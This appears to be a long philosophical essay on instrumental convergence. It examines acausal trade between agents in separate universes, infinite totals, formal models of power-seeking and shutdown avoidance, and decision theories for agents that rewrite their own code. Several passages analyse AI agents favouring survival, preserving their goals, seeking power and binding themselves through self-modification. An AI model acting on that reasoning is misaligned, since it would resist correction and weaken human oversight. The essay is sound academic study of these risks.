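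If b is 1/2, each agent should spend half its resources on the other product, and everyone gets about 41 per cent more than without cooperation. If b is 1/4, the best share falls to a tenth and the gain to about 5 per cent. If b is 1/10, the gain is about 0.6 per cent. The gain falls faster than b because each agent expects less help from rarer partners and so has less reason to help them. Treutlein finds the same roughly quadratic fall in his square-root example. With logarithmic returns, where extra resources lose their value faster, the gains shrink more slowly.

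Treutlein's results about equilibrium are a bigger problem for the wide view. When agents treat one another's choices as independent, each serves its own goals in its own universe. To allow for correlated choices, Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, which are joint beliefs about everyone's acts under which each agent's act has the best expected outcome given that it performs that act. He proves that any Pareto improvement on the uncooperative outcome can be such an equilibrium. Evidential reasoning is therefore consistent with cooperation, but it is consistent with many different compromises, so knowing that agents will cooperate isn't enough to predict what they will make.

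All-worlds agents would have to arrive at the same weights without talking. Oesterheld suggested putting everyone's utility functions on a common scale and adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal, might be a natural point for agents to settle on. But it's unclear what "without a deal" means for agents that never bargain, and he shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise. Until somebody solves these problems, the claim that all-worlds agents would look for a shared objective is better supported than the claim that they would find one.

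Acausal normalcy, from the Effective Altruism Forum essay discussed earlier, relies less on exact bargains. Its proponent thinks agents should spend less time on trades with particular partners and more on what agents everywhere could broadly agree to. The main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences, computer firewalls and national borders. A norm against crossing them without consent could suit agents whose other goals have little in common.

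The proponent also argues that agents can use short proofs to settle on a norm, without needing to simulate one another. The argument uses Payor's lemma. Let x be "everyone in the group keeps the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose that the members keep the norm if they can prove that □x implies x. Since x implies that □x implies x, if x is provable, then "□x implies x" is provable too, and the members keep the norm. This argument is itself a proof that □x implies x, so the condition is met and the members keep the norm.

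The proof works only for agents that are built to act on such proofs and know this about one another. The proponent strongly suspects that acausal norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. This is a serious reason to doubt that such norms are convergent.

### When the totals are infinite

All of this assumes that an agent can add up outcomes across worlds, which may be impossible if the universe is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) traces this problem through work by Bostrom and several other philosophers. On the simplest arithmetic, adding a hundred paperclips to infinitely many does not change the total. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls this the worst case for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, since no finite difference would affect the value of the world.

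The objection applies to much more than distant cooperation. An agent that cared only about the total would have no reason to make paperclips at home, want electricity, or stay switched on. The wide range would then include goals for which nothing is a useful means.

One reply is to compare acts by stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* presents as a better guide than expected value in infinite worlds. One act stochastically dominates another if it never lowers the chance of reaching any given total and raises it for some totals. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the total is infinite whatever it does, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the total is finite and that it can add a hundred clips. Expected value doesn't favour either option, because both have an infinite expected total. But making the clips stochastically dominates not making them, so the agent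 has a reason to act, though only because the universe might be finite. Distant partners then matter only if a finite universe would still be large enough to contain them.

Another reply replaces totals with densities, such as the number of clips per cubic light year. A hundred clips make no difference to the density of clips in an infinite universe, so a causal agent with this goal still has no reason to act. An evidential agent may have a reason, but only because its choice is correlated with those of distant agents. If similar agents are spread evenly through space, its decision to make clips is evidence that they are making clips too, and that the density is higher.

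Some number systems also allow infinite totals to differ. With hyperreal numbers, an infinite total plus a hundred is larger than the original, so local acts can again change the total. *Evaluating the Infinite* uses these numbers to add up value over a region that grows to an infinite size ω. If value has a constant density ρ, a growing cube gives a total of 8ρω³ and a growing sphere gives (4/3)πρω³, and raising the density everywhere raises the total. But the total depends on the shape of the region, and rearranging infinitely many values can change it. According to the paper, the method needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

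A simpler approach is to give each world a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted total of clips is then finite if there is a limit to how many clips any one world can hold. But if the weights fall with distance from the agent, the goal is indexical again, and most of the weight may be on worlds near the agent. Weights that don't depend on the agent avoid this. Quantum mechanics gives such weights to branches, but they don't provide a way to compare distant regions of space.

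Any of these replies might rescue the all-worlds goal, but each adds something to it. That weakens the argument that began with the plain wording of "as many paperclips as possible". In an infinite universe, an agent can't choose what to do from that wording alone and also needs a rule for comparing infinite outcomes. The wide view may therefore need an extra clause about how to count paperclips, much as the narrow view needs one to specify which paperclips count.

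### Guessing what strangers want

Even with a way to count, an agent has to know what its distant partners want it to make. Oesterheld discusses a version of this worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin an attempt to promote them. A mind that understood everything people value except their dislike of monotony might replay one ideal experience forever. If evolved beings elsewhere have equally fragile values, well-meant help from another universe could be worth nothing to them.

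Oesterheld replies that helpers don't need perfect knowledge of others' values. People can't describe even their own values in detail, yet they help one another. He thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution can support educated guesses about what other civilisations value. He would also leave much of this work to our descendants, who should be better at it.

In the clips-and-staples trade, the gap between p and q had to be more than 1/3. If distant helpers guess right only a fraction k of the time, and wrong guesses produce nothing of value, then k(p − q) has to be more than 1/3. The helpers therefore need to guess right just over a third of the time if the correlation is perfect, and about 42 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.8. That accuracy doesn't look impossible for goals that evolution tends to produce.

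The prospects of cooperation look much worse for the goals that made the convergence thesis interesting. A distant agent has no particular reason to expect evolution to lead to anyone wanting paperclips or a count of the sand on Boracay. A machine with such a goal may get nothing from its potential partners, even if it cares about every world and reasons just as they do, because none of them would think of producing what it wants.

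## The view that every convergence claim must name its class of goals

By the end of the 2026 argument about acausal blackmail, the two participants disagreed about less than it seemed. Each had conceded part of the other's case, and their remaining dispute was largely about a word.

On a third view, that dispute has no answer because "convergent" is incomplete. A claim that some subgoal is convergent has no truth value until someone specifies a class of goals and a way of counting them, just as a claim that a shop is nearby has none until someone specifies what it should be near. It would be consistent to claim, for example, that distant cooperation is not convergent for single-world goals but is convergent for all-worlds goals that other agents can guess.

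The way of counting goals matters as much as the class. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with unknown desires that faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. He proves that infinitely many possible desires favour each act. A claim about "most goals" therefore needs a measure, a rule that gives sets of goals a size or a probability, because a simple head count can't show that more than half of them favour one act.

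### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, manage without a measure. Their agent acts on a universe of n regions. At each step it chooses an action for every region, and the resources it holds limit the actions available. Its utility is the sum of its scores for the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The main theorems are about a region to which the agent gives the same score whatever happens there. If the agent can extract resources from this region without lasting loss, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy includes extracting resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

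In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible in every region except one, which it gives no weight. If the other regions start with enough zeros, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it gives no weight.

These results hold for every goal that meets the conditions, not just most of them, but they don't show how many goals meet the conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore go beyond what they have proved when they add that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to pursue such subgoals.

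### Shuffled rewards and random desires

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a model in 2021 that defines "most". As Thorstad presents it, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and later rewards count for less. To compare two acts, one takes any assignment of rewards to states, shuffles the rewards among the states in every permitted way, and checks which act is better each time. Most goals favour the first act over the second if at least as many of the shuffled assignments favour the first as favour the second.

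Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in either of two rooms. The rewards for the three final states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six ways to assign them. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on.

The general theorem is about acts that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possibilities after one act include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another, then most goals in this sense favour the act with more possibilities. The model also has a measure of how much power a state gives the agent:

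Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over uncertainty about the rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. States with more options have at least as much power for most goals.

Gallow uses probabilities instead of counting shuffles. He represents a desire as a score for every way the world might be, for all the agent knows. He draws the scores at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to be a given distance above that expected score as the same distance below it, and learning the scores of some worlds reveals nothing about the others. He proves that, under these conditions, an agent facing a one-off decision is exactly as likely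 to prefer the first of any two acts as the second.

With three or more acts and normally distributed scores, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected score of an act with many possible results is an average of many random scores, so it tends to be middling. An act with one sure result is more likely to score extremely well or extremely badly. In an example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, the agent has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the act that leaves the least to chance, and about 33 and 29 per cent chances of choosing the other two.

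Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will certainly take the first prize. It compares the better of two random scores with a third random score. If all the scores come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

A similar comparison shows a bias towards acts that may bring more choices later, but Gallow warns that this isn't a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. If nothing else differs, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to start with Russian roulette, because that may bring more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning.

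### When the class still leaves the answer open

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. His agents assign utilities to the final outcomes of a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each chance event. He draws their utility functions from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

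He distinguishes three grades of convergence. A ranking of two situations is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. For each grade, this must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Preferring one situation to another is strictly convergent if the first offers every lottery the second does and some more. The preference is absolutely convergent if the first extends the range in every direction, and only weakly convergent if the first offers a relabelled copy of the second's range and some more.

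Tarsney thinks survival is partly vindicated as a convergent subgoal because a surviving agent could do nothing and so get whatever would have happened if it had died. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a surviving agent can either do nothing or make paperclips. If goals can depend only on whether there are paperclips, dying is never strictly better than surviving. An agent that prefers paperclips survives, and one that prefers their absence is indifferent between surviving and dying. If indifferent agents toss a coin, a random agent survives three times in four.

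Gallow's agents can also care about how an outcome came about. "Dead without paperclips", "alive without paperclips" and "alive with paperclips" then get separate scores. If those scores come from the same distribution, dying is best a third of the time. Changing what goals can be about changes the result, even though the agent's options stay the same.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations is convergent, even in the weakest sense. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and face equal odds of the other two. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

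An agent that is easy to please scores two outcomes 1 and the third 0, so it can expect 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 0.8 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please scores one outcome 1 and the others 0, so it can expect 0.5 from eliminating a bad outcome and 0.6 from boosting the good one. Which situation most agents would choose therefore depends on how many are easy to please. Treating outcomes alike can't determine that, because neither description favours a particular outcome.

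The strongest support for the third view is that "most agents would choose this" can be true under one way of counting and false under another, even after someone has decided to include every utility function in the class and treat all outcomes equally.

### Where copies and distant places fit

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Gallow, and Tarsney do not discuss indexical or all-worlds goals, and neither does Thorstad's account of the model by Turner and colleagues, but the form of each model shows whether such goals would fit it.

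Each model describes one agent, whose position in the world is fixed. An indexical goal u(w, c) scores a world w from a centre c, but if c never changes, the score depends only on w. "That I survive" and "that this machine survive" then get the same scores. Any of these models could include an indexical goal, but it would be indistinguishable from an impersonal one. Telling them apart would take at least two instances with the same goal and different positions.

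Survival is especially awkward to represent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They suggest that certain states of a region could represent the agent's death by removing all its useful actions, but they call such devices somewhat ad hoc.

An all-worlds goal would fit the model, but caring about worlds the agent can't interact with would not change its choices. Suppose the agent can't affect one of the regions and gets no resources from it. That region's score is then the same under every strategy, so it cancels out of every comparison, however much the agent cares about the region. The model doesn't represent what an act is evidence for, so a correlation between the agent's choice and one made in that region can't change this.

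In the model by Turner and colleagues, the agent receives rewards from the states it visits, which suits single-world goals. A modeller could include distant events in the description of a state, but Thorstad's account does not require this.

Gallow's worlds are ways things might be for all the agent knows, so they could include what happens in places it can't reach. If they do, his random draw almost never produces a single-world goal. Such a goal must give the same score to any two worlds that differ only in unreachable places, and independent draws from a continuous distribution have zero probability of matching exactly. If the worlds describe only the reachable universe, every goal he can draw is a single-world goal. Tarsney's list of final outcomes raises the same question of what to include. Drawing goals "at random" therefore can't settle the dispute between the narrow and wide views,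 because someone must first choose what the listed worlds cover.

### Why a random goal gains nothing from distant cooperation

Gallow's result about even odds creates a problem for the wide view when applied to distant agents. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney applies it this way, but doing so takes only one extra assumption, that a goal assigns a score to each combination of what happens here and what happens elsewhere.

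Take agents A and B again, which live in separate universes and make paperclips or staples, and suppose that their choices are perfectly correlated. If A makes staples, there will be 300 staples in A's universe and 300 clips in B's. If A makes clips, there will be 100 clips in A's universe and 100 staples in B's. If A's goal is to have as many clips as possible, these joint outcomes are worth 300 and 100, so A prefers the first. If its goal is to have as few clips as possible, they are worth −300 and −100, so it prefers the second. If the random draw of goals favours no label, A is equally likely to prefer either joint outcome, so it cooperates half the time.

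The argument accounts for the correlation. Gallow allows the probabilities in his expected-utility formula to be conditional on the act, as evidential decision theory requires, and the odds are still even. The correlation changes what A should expect elsewhere, but under a random goal that change is as likely to be a loss as a gain.

Tarsney's weaker conditions allow some exceptions. Let p and q again be the chances that B makes clips if A makes staples and if A makes clips, respectively. When p and q add up to 1, relabelling the joint outcomes turns one of A's options into the other, so the odds are even under his conditions too. The odds can be uneven if p is 0.9 and q is 0.5. Each universe can end up with either product, which gives four joint outcomes. If goals in the class score one outcome 1, another 0.4 and the other two 0, with every arrangement equally likely, only a third of the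 goals favour making staples. If the scores are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, two thirds do. Distributions very close to these would meet Tarsney's conditions. The odds can therefore move in either direction depending on how easily the agents are satisfied, but B helping A is not the cause.

Gallow gets even odds for any two acts in a one-off choice, including acts that bring in resources. In a sequence of choices, acts that keep options open do better because an agent with the same goal will choose among the options later, and that choice will serve the goal, whatever it is. B has no such tie to A's goal, so the objection to distant cooperation still holds.

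Suppose instead that B can work out what A wants and, if A cooperates, picks the distant outcome A would like best. B's act would then change with A's goal, so shuffling A's scores no longer turns the help into harm. Distant help can make cooperation convergent over a class of goals that favours no label only if the helpers tailor it to the cooperator's goal.

Even that isn't enough for agents to benefit from cooperating. They must also have something to gain from trade, as A and B did with clips and staples. Suppose each agent can make any of nine products, and A scores each product at random between 0 and 1, separately for each universe. If both agents serve their own goals, A makes its favourite product for its own universe, which it scores 0.9 on average, and B makes something A scores 0.5 on average. If they serve each other's goals, A makes something it scores 0.5 on average, and B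 makes A's favourite for B's universe, which A scores 0.9 on average. A can expect a total of 1.4 either way, so it gains nothing by cooperating.

The wide view therefore can't get much support from making its range as wide as possible. No distant agent would have reason to guess a goal drawn at random from all the functions on joint outcomes. The case for distant cooperation needs a smaller class of goals, much like the one Oesterheld's five conditions pick out.

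### How much more a prediction needs

Thorstad separates three claims to show how strong a thesis the argument from power-seeking needs. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the argument needs, is the claim that they are likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

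Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, one therefore has to consider everything an agent cares about and what it would have to give up. A class of isolated goals, such as "that there be paperclips", leaves this out.

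Thorstad also objects to treating the number of shuffled reward functions as a guide to behaviour. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but he doubts he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to be a criminal.

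His Dreamland example applies the same objection to shutdown. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which might differ in how many sheep the agent counts. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. One could accept this, in which case designers might remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or one could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

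This is a good objection to forecasting directly from the count, but it doesn't refute the theorems. It has less force against Tarsney, who uses random goals to represent an observer's ignorance and explicitly doesn't claim that real AI agents will have anything like random goals.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner accepts that this kind of result needs assumptions about the agent as well as its environment. He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, its rules of thumb and its way of searching for plans. When a reader objected that "psychology" suggests a human-like mind, he agreed that the point was about a system's internal processes, but he kept the word.

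Some people argue that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve a very hard technological goal, with shorter plans given more weight, would very probably be deadly. Turner calls this "success-conditioned convergence", because "most" now refers to successful plans instead of goals. But weighting plans by length assumes something about how an AI finds and selects them. An AI averse to lying might reject a short plan that relies on deception and keep looking for an honest one, even if that made success less likely. A complete convergence claim would therefore have to specify both the class of goals and how agents turn goals into plans.

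### Whether a relative claim predicts anything

The obvious objection to the third view is that it makes convergence too easy to establish. Collecting staples is a convergent subgoal for the class of goals that require stapled documents, but that result is trivial. A claim limited to one class of goals is also of little use to the observers Bostrom wanted to help, because they can't tell whether an agent's goal belongs to that class.

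A defender can reply that the observer doesn't need to know which class the goal belongs to, only how likely each class is. If the classes don't overlap and together cover every possible goal, the chance that an agent pursues subgoal X is

P(X) = Σ P(G) · P(X | G)

where P(G) is the chance that its goal belongs to class G, and P(X | G) is the chance that an agent with a goal in that class pursues X.

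Suppose that 90 per cent of agents would acquire resources whether their goals were single-world or all-worlds, but that only agents with all-worlds goals would cooperate with distant agents, and 40 per cent of them would. If 5 per cent of agents have all-worlds goals, the observer should expect 90 per cent of agents to acquire resources and 2 per cent to cooperate with distant agents. If half have all-worlds goals, the first figure is still 90 per cent but the second rises to 20 per cent. With these numbers, the dispute about scope doesn't matter for predicting resource acquisition, but predictions of distant cooperation depend almost entirely on how many agents have all-worlds goals.

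People already reason like this when they don't know a goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could infer that aliens with advanced technology built it without knowing its purpose, because many goals they might have would make them likely to build such a machine. The inference works because we treat some goals as more likely than others, even if we never write down the probabilities.

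The drawback of this reply is that the theorems don't supply the probabilities it needs. Gallow thinks this calls for careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Thorstad thinks arguments about power-seeking may need assumptions about a system's design, its capacity to learn and its training. This will disappoint anyone who wanted to predict an AI's behaviour without knowing anything about its goals.

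Tarsney identifies one case where the probabilities should matter less. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An observer who expects an AI to have a good chance of gaining such power can therefore predict more without knowing its goal, provided the AI wouldn't have to sacrifice too much and its alternatives aren't very good. But if outcomes include events in unreachable places, an agent could control everything within its reach and still be far from absolute power.

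## How much depends on the decision rule

An agent can want paperclips everywhere and still ignore every agent it can't affect. Agent A made staples to suit agent B, in another universe, because it treated its own choice as evidence about B's. Suppose A has the same goal but follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the outcomes they cause. A can't affect what B does, so it assigns the same probability, r, to B making clips whether A makes clips or staples. The expected number of clips is then 300r if A makes staples and 100 + 300r if A makes clips, so A makes clips even if it knows that B reasons exactly as it does.

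Adding all-worlds goals to the convergence thesis is therefore not enough to make distant cooperation convergent. Causal agents can fail to coordinate even when they all want the same thing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) shows this with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She can safely take any finite number of slices, but she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Infinitely many advisers sit in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice and caring only about Eve.

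Adviser 37 reasons that Eve should have his slice whatever the others decide. If they take finitely many slices, one more does no harm, and if they take infinitely many, she has lost the Garden anyway. Every adviser reasons this way, so Eve loses the Garden. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his slice would make him more confident that they refuse theirs. An evidential decision theorist would count that as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, would not. The advisers share an impersonal goal and care about the result of every adviser's choice, but under causal decision theory the correlation between their choices gives them no reason to refuse.

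### Goals and rules together

Each cell of this table shows whether a correlated choice in an unreachable universe gives the agent a reason to act.

| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-world goal** | No. The agent can't cause the distant choice, and its goal ignores the results. | No. The agent's act is evidence about the distant choice, but its goal ignores the results. | Usually no. It can if the agent ranks its plans as if it didn't yet know which universe it was in. |
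| **All-worlds goal** | No. The goal covers the results, but the agent can't cause them. | Yes, if the correlation and the gains are large enough. | Yes, if the agent's plan also settles the distant choice or is evidence about it. |

Suppose a program has the single-world goal of maximizing clips in whichever universe it is in, which is equally likely to be universe 1 or universe 2. In universe 2, it can destroy one of its own clips. In universe 1, a predictor gives it ten clips if it predicts that the program would destroy the clip in universe 2. Before the program learns which universe it is in, the plan to destroy the clip is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1, or 4.5 clips. An updateless agent therefore follows the plan even after learning that it is in universe 2, where it can't receive the ten clips. Causal and evidential agents keep the clip, because they take into account that they are in universe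 2 when they decide.

This is a version of the counterfactual mugging puzzle, and the result depends on what "my universe" means in the goal. If the program's goal was always to have clips in universe 2 specifically, the ten clips never counted toward it, so the program has no reason to destroy anything.

Planning in advance also isn't enough to produce the "yes" for all-worlds goals. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule much like updateless decision theory, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to follow the strategy that scores highest on

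CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here s is a strategy that gives an act for every decision the agent might face, ic is the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu is its initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder whose meaning differs between the evidential and causal versions of the rule. In the evidential version, ic(w : s) is the probability of world w given that the agent follows s, so following s can be evidence about what similar strangers do. The causal version doesn't count it as evidence about them.

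Meacham also sketches a rule for coordinating different agents. Each agent picks the best joint strategy, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent, and then plays its own part in it. He doesn't apply this rule to trade, but it does badly in the case of A and B. A ranks joint strategies by the number of clips they produce, so it picks the one in which both agents make clips, for a total of 400. B picks the one in which both make staples. A therefore makes clips and B makes staples, so each gets 100 units of what it wants instead of the 300 it would have got from trading. A rule for coordination doesn't produce a compromise if each agent judges joint strategies by its own goal.

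### A rewrite at noon

An agent that follows causal decision theory may stop following it if it can change its own code. Newcomb's problem shows what it would change into. In this problem, an agent can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

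Under the evidential reasoning that Oesterheld and Conitzer set out, an agent should take only the closed box, because it can then expect about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 if it takes both. A causal agent takes both boxes because it reasons that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and that the open box adds $1,000 either way.

Now suppose a causal agent will face this choice at 15:00 and can rewrite its code at noon. If the predictor scans the agent at 13:00, it will read the new code, so the rewrite will cause the prediction. A successor that takes one box would get $1,000,000, because the predictor would fill the closed box, while a successor that takes both would get $1,000. The causal agent therefore follows its own decision rule in writing the one-box successor.

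If the predictor scanned the agent at 11:00, nothing that happens at noon can change what is in the closed box. A successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one that doesn't, so the causal agent writes a successor that takes both. This holds even if the predictor could foresee the rewrite from the old code. Writing a one-box successor would then be strong evidence that the closed box was full, but a causal agent chooses acts only for their effects.

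Arbital's *Son of CDT* (CDT stands for "causal decision theory") describes this successor. The moment when the old agent produced the successor's code has "magical significance" for how the successor acts. Clock time is only a rough guide to whether it will take one box or both. If the predictor copied the old agent's code at 11:00 but didn't examine the copy until 14:00, the successor would still take both boxes, because the rewrite couldn't affect the copy.

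The successor follows neither causal decision theory nor timeless decision theory. Causal decision theory would take both boxes at 15:00 whenever the scan took place. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* treats a choice as the output of a computation that other computations may depend on, correlate with, or reason about abstractly without simulating it exactly. The predictor's forecast depends on that output equally whether the scan takes place at 11:00 or 13:00, so an agent using timeless decision theory takes one box in both cases.

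Functional decision theory is a later theory of the same kind. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, its proponents judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The theory recommends cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes are transparent. Both theories can give an agent with an all-worlds goal reasons to consider distant choices. Functional decision theory's implications for agents that merely reason alike are less clear, because it lacks a complete formal statement.

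### The general case for binding oneself

The rewrite at noon is an example of what philosophers call binding, which means irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. Binding would have helped Eve even without any advisers. If she decides about the slices one after another, and each decision has no influence on the later ones, she will take every slice for the same reason the advisers did. In Meacham's version, the slices are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10, so Eve ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first million slices, she would get nearly all the apple and keep the Garden.

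Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome the power to bind themselves, and that agents without it may suffer even if their reasoning is sound. Eve's values don't change, so the benefit doesn't depend on protecting her against temptation. An agent that wants clips or theorems instead of apples can face decisions with the same structure, so self-binding is a reasonable candidate for a convergent subgoal.

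The answer to what the agent should bind itself to do is less general, because it depends on what the agent knows about the predictors around it. Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor gives the million to agents disposed to take two boxes. Suppose an agent must choose one disposition for life and can't tell which kind of predictor it will meet. If a fraction f of predictors reward one-boxing, a one-boxer can expect $1,000,000f. A two-boxer gets $1,000 from those predictors and $1,001,000 from the others. One-boxing is the better disposition only if f is greater than 0.5005.

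### Why no rewrite reaches another universe

Binding itself helps a causal agent only with outcomes that the binding causes. Meacham points out that if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, even a causal agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because it could not have bound itself before the forecast.

An unreachable universe is always in the position of that forecast, however long the agent waits. Let P_s(h) be the probability that h would happen in the agent's own universe if it installed successor s. For a causal agent, the value of installing s is

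V(s) = Σ P_s(h) · u(h) + w · Σ P(e) · v(e)

As before, the second sum covers what happens everywhere else, and it disappears for a single-world goal. For an all-worlds goal it may be enormous, but it doesn't contain s, so it adds the same amount to the value of every successor and doesn't change their ranking. A therefore installs a successor that makes clips, because one that makes staples would mean 100 fewer clips at home and no more elsewhere.

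This is why the second participant in the 2026 argument said that convergence towards acausal deals covers only deals that start after the rewrite. That excludes all deals with unreachable universes, because none of them starts "after" the rewrite in the relevant sense. Quantum branches are an exception if the agent rewrites itself before they split, because the rewrite then affects every branch, just as a commitment made before copying affects every copy.

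A causal agent might conceivably install a timeless successor because a rule without a special moment is simpler to write. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the agent loses by it. With predictors that have already made their scans, it loses $1,000 each time. A could lose every clip it would have made at home, so it has a strong reason to build a more complicated successor.

Rewriting affects evidential agents differently. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent sees their contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them and it takes both. The predictor expects this, so such agents usually find only $1,000. Meacham observes that an evidential agent that can bind itself will therefore commit, before it looks, to taking one box.

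The same reasoning applies to A if it follows evidential decision theory. A might worry that it will one day work out what B has done. Its own choice would then give it no further evidence about B, and it would go back to making clips. If B reasons in the same way, A should expect both of them to do this. A therefore has reason to bind itself in advance to making staples, which moves it towards updateless decision theory. If A follows causal decision theory instead, it has the same goal and the same power to rewrite itself, but no reason to move in that direction.

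Causal decision theory leaves agents poorer in Newcomb's problem, but evidential decision theory can leave them poorer in other cases, so Newcomb's problem alone doesn't show that capable agents would already have abandoned causal decision theory. Meacham relates an example by Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

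An evidential agent prefers winning $2 if told that it will win and losing only $1 if told that it will lose, so it always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7. A causal agent ignores the message, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An evidential agent could avoid the loss by binding itself before it hears the message, so the example doesn't show that the two rules do equally well for agents that can rewrite themselves. But even where evidential agents do better, a causal agent has no reason to copy them unless copying them causes it to do better. Their success could make evidential reasoning more common only if something else, such as a designer who compares results, selects agents that use it.

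### Predictors and copies within reach

An agent that wants something only for itself, in its own universe, can still have acausal reasons to act. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the money goes to the agent and the boxes are in front of it, so the full payoff counts toward its goal. An evidential agent with this goal takes one box, while a causal agent has reason to rewrite itself to take one box before the predictor scans it.

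Blackmail can have the same structure. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. Once threatened, an agent may do best by paying, but it would have avoided the threat if he had expected it to refuse. Schwarz notes that functional decision theory recommends exposing the blackmailer. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before the blackmailer studies it would adopt the same policy, even if it cared only about its own survival.

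Copies can also matter to an indexical agent if their acts affect it, as in the earlier dilemma where each instance could press left to get one clip for itself or right to give the other instance three. Suppose the instances are no longer exact duplicates. Let p be the chance that the other instance presses right given that this one does, and q the chance that the other presses right given that this one presses left. An evidential instance expects 3p clips from pressing right and 1 + 3q from pressing left, so it presses right when p − q is greater than 1/3. The same threshold applies to A's trade with B when A counts clips everywhere.

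### Whether a little doubt is enough

So far, each agent has been certain of its decision rule. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should usually follow the evidential one, even if the causal one seems much more likely to be right. Wide goals combined with this argument support acausal reasoning better than wide goals alone.

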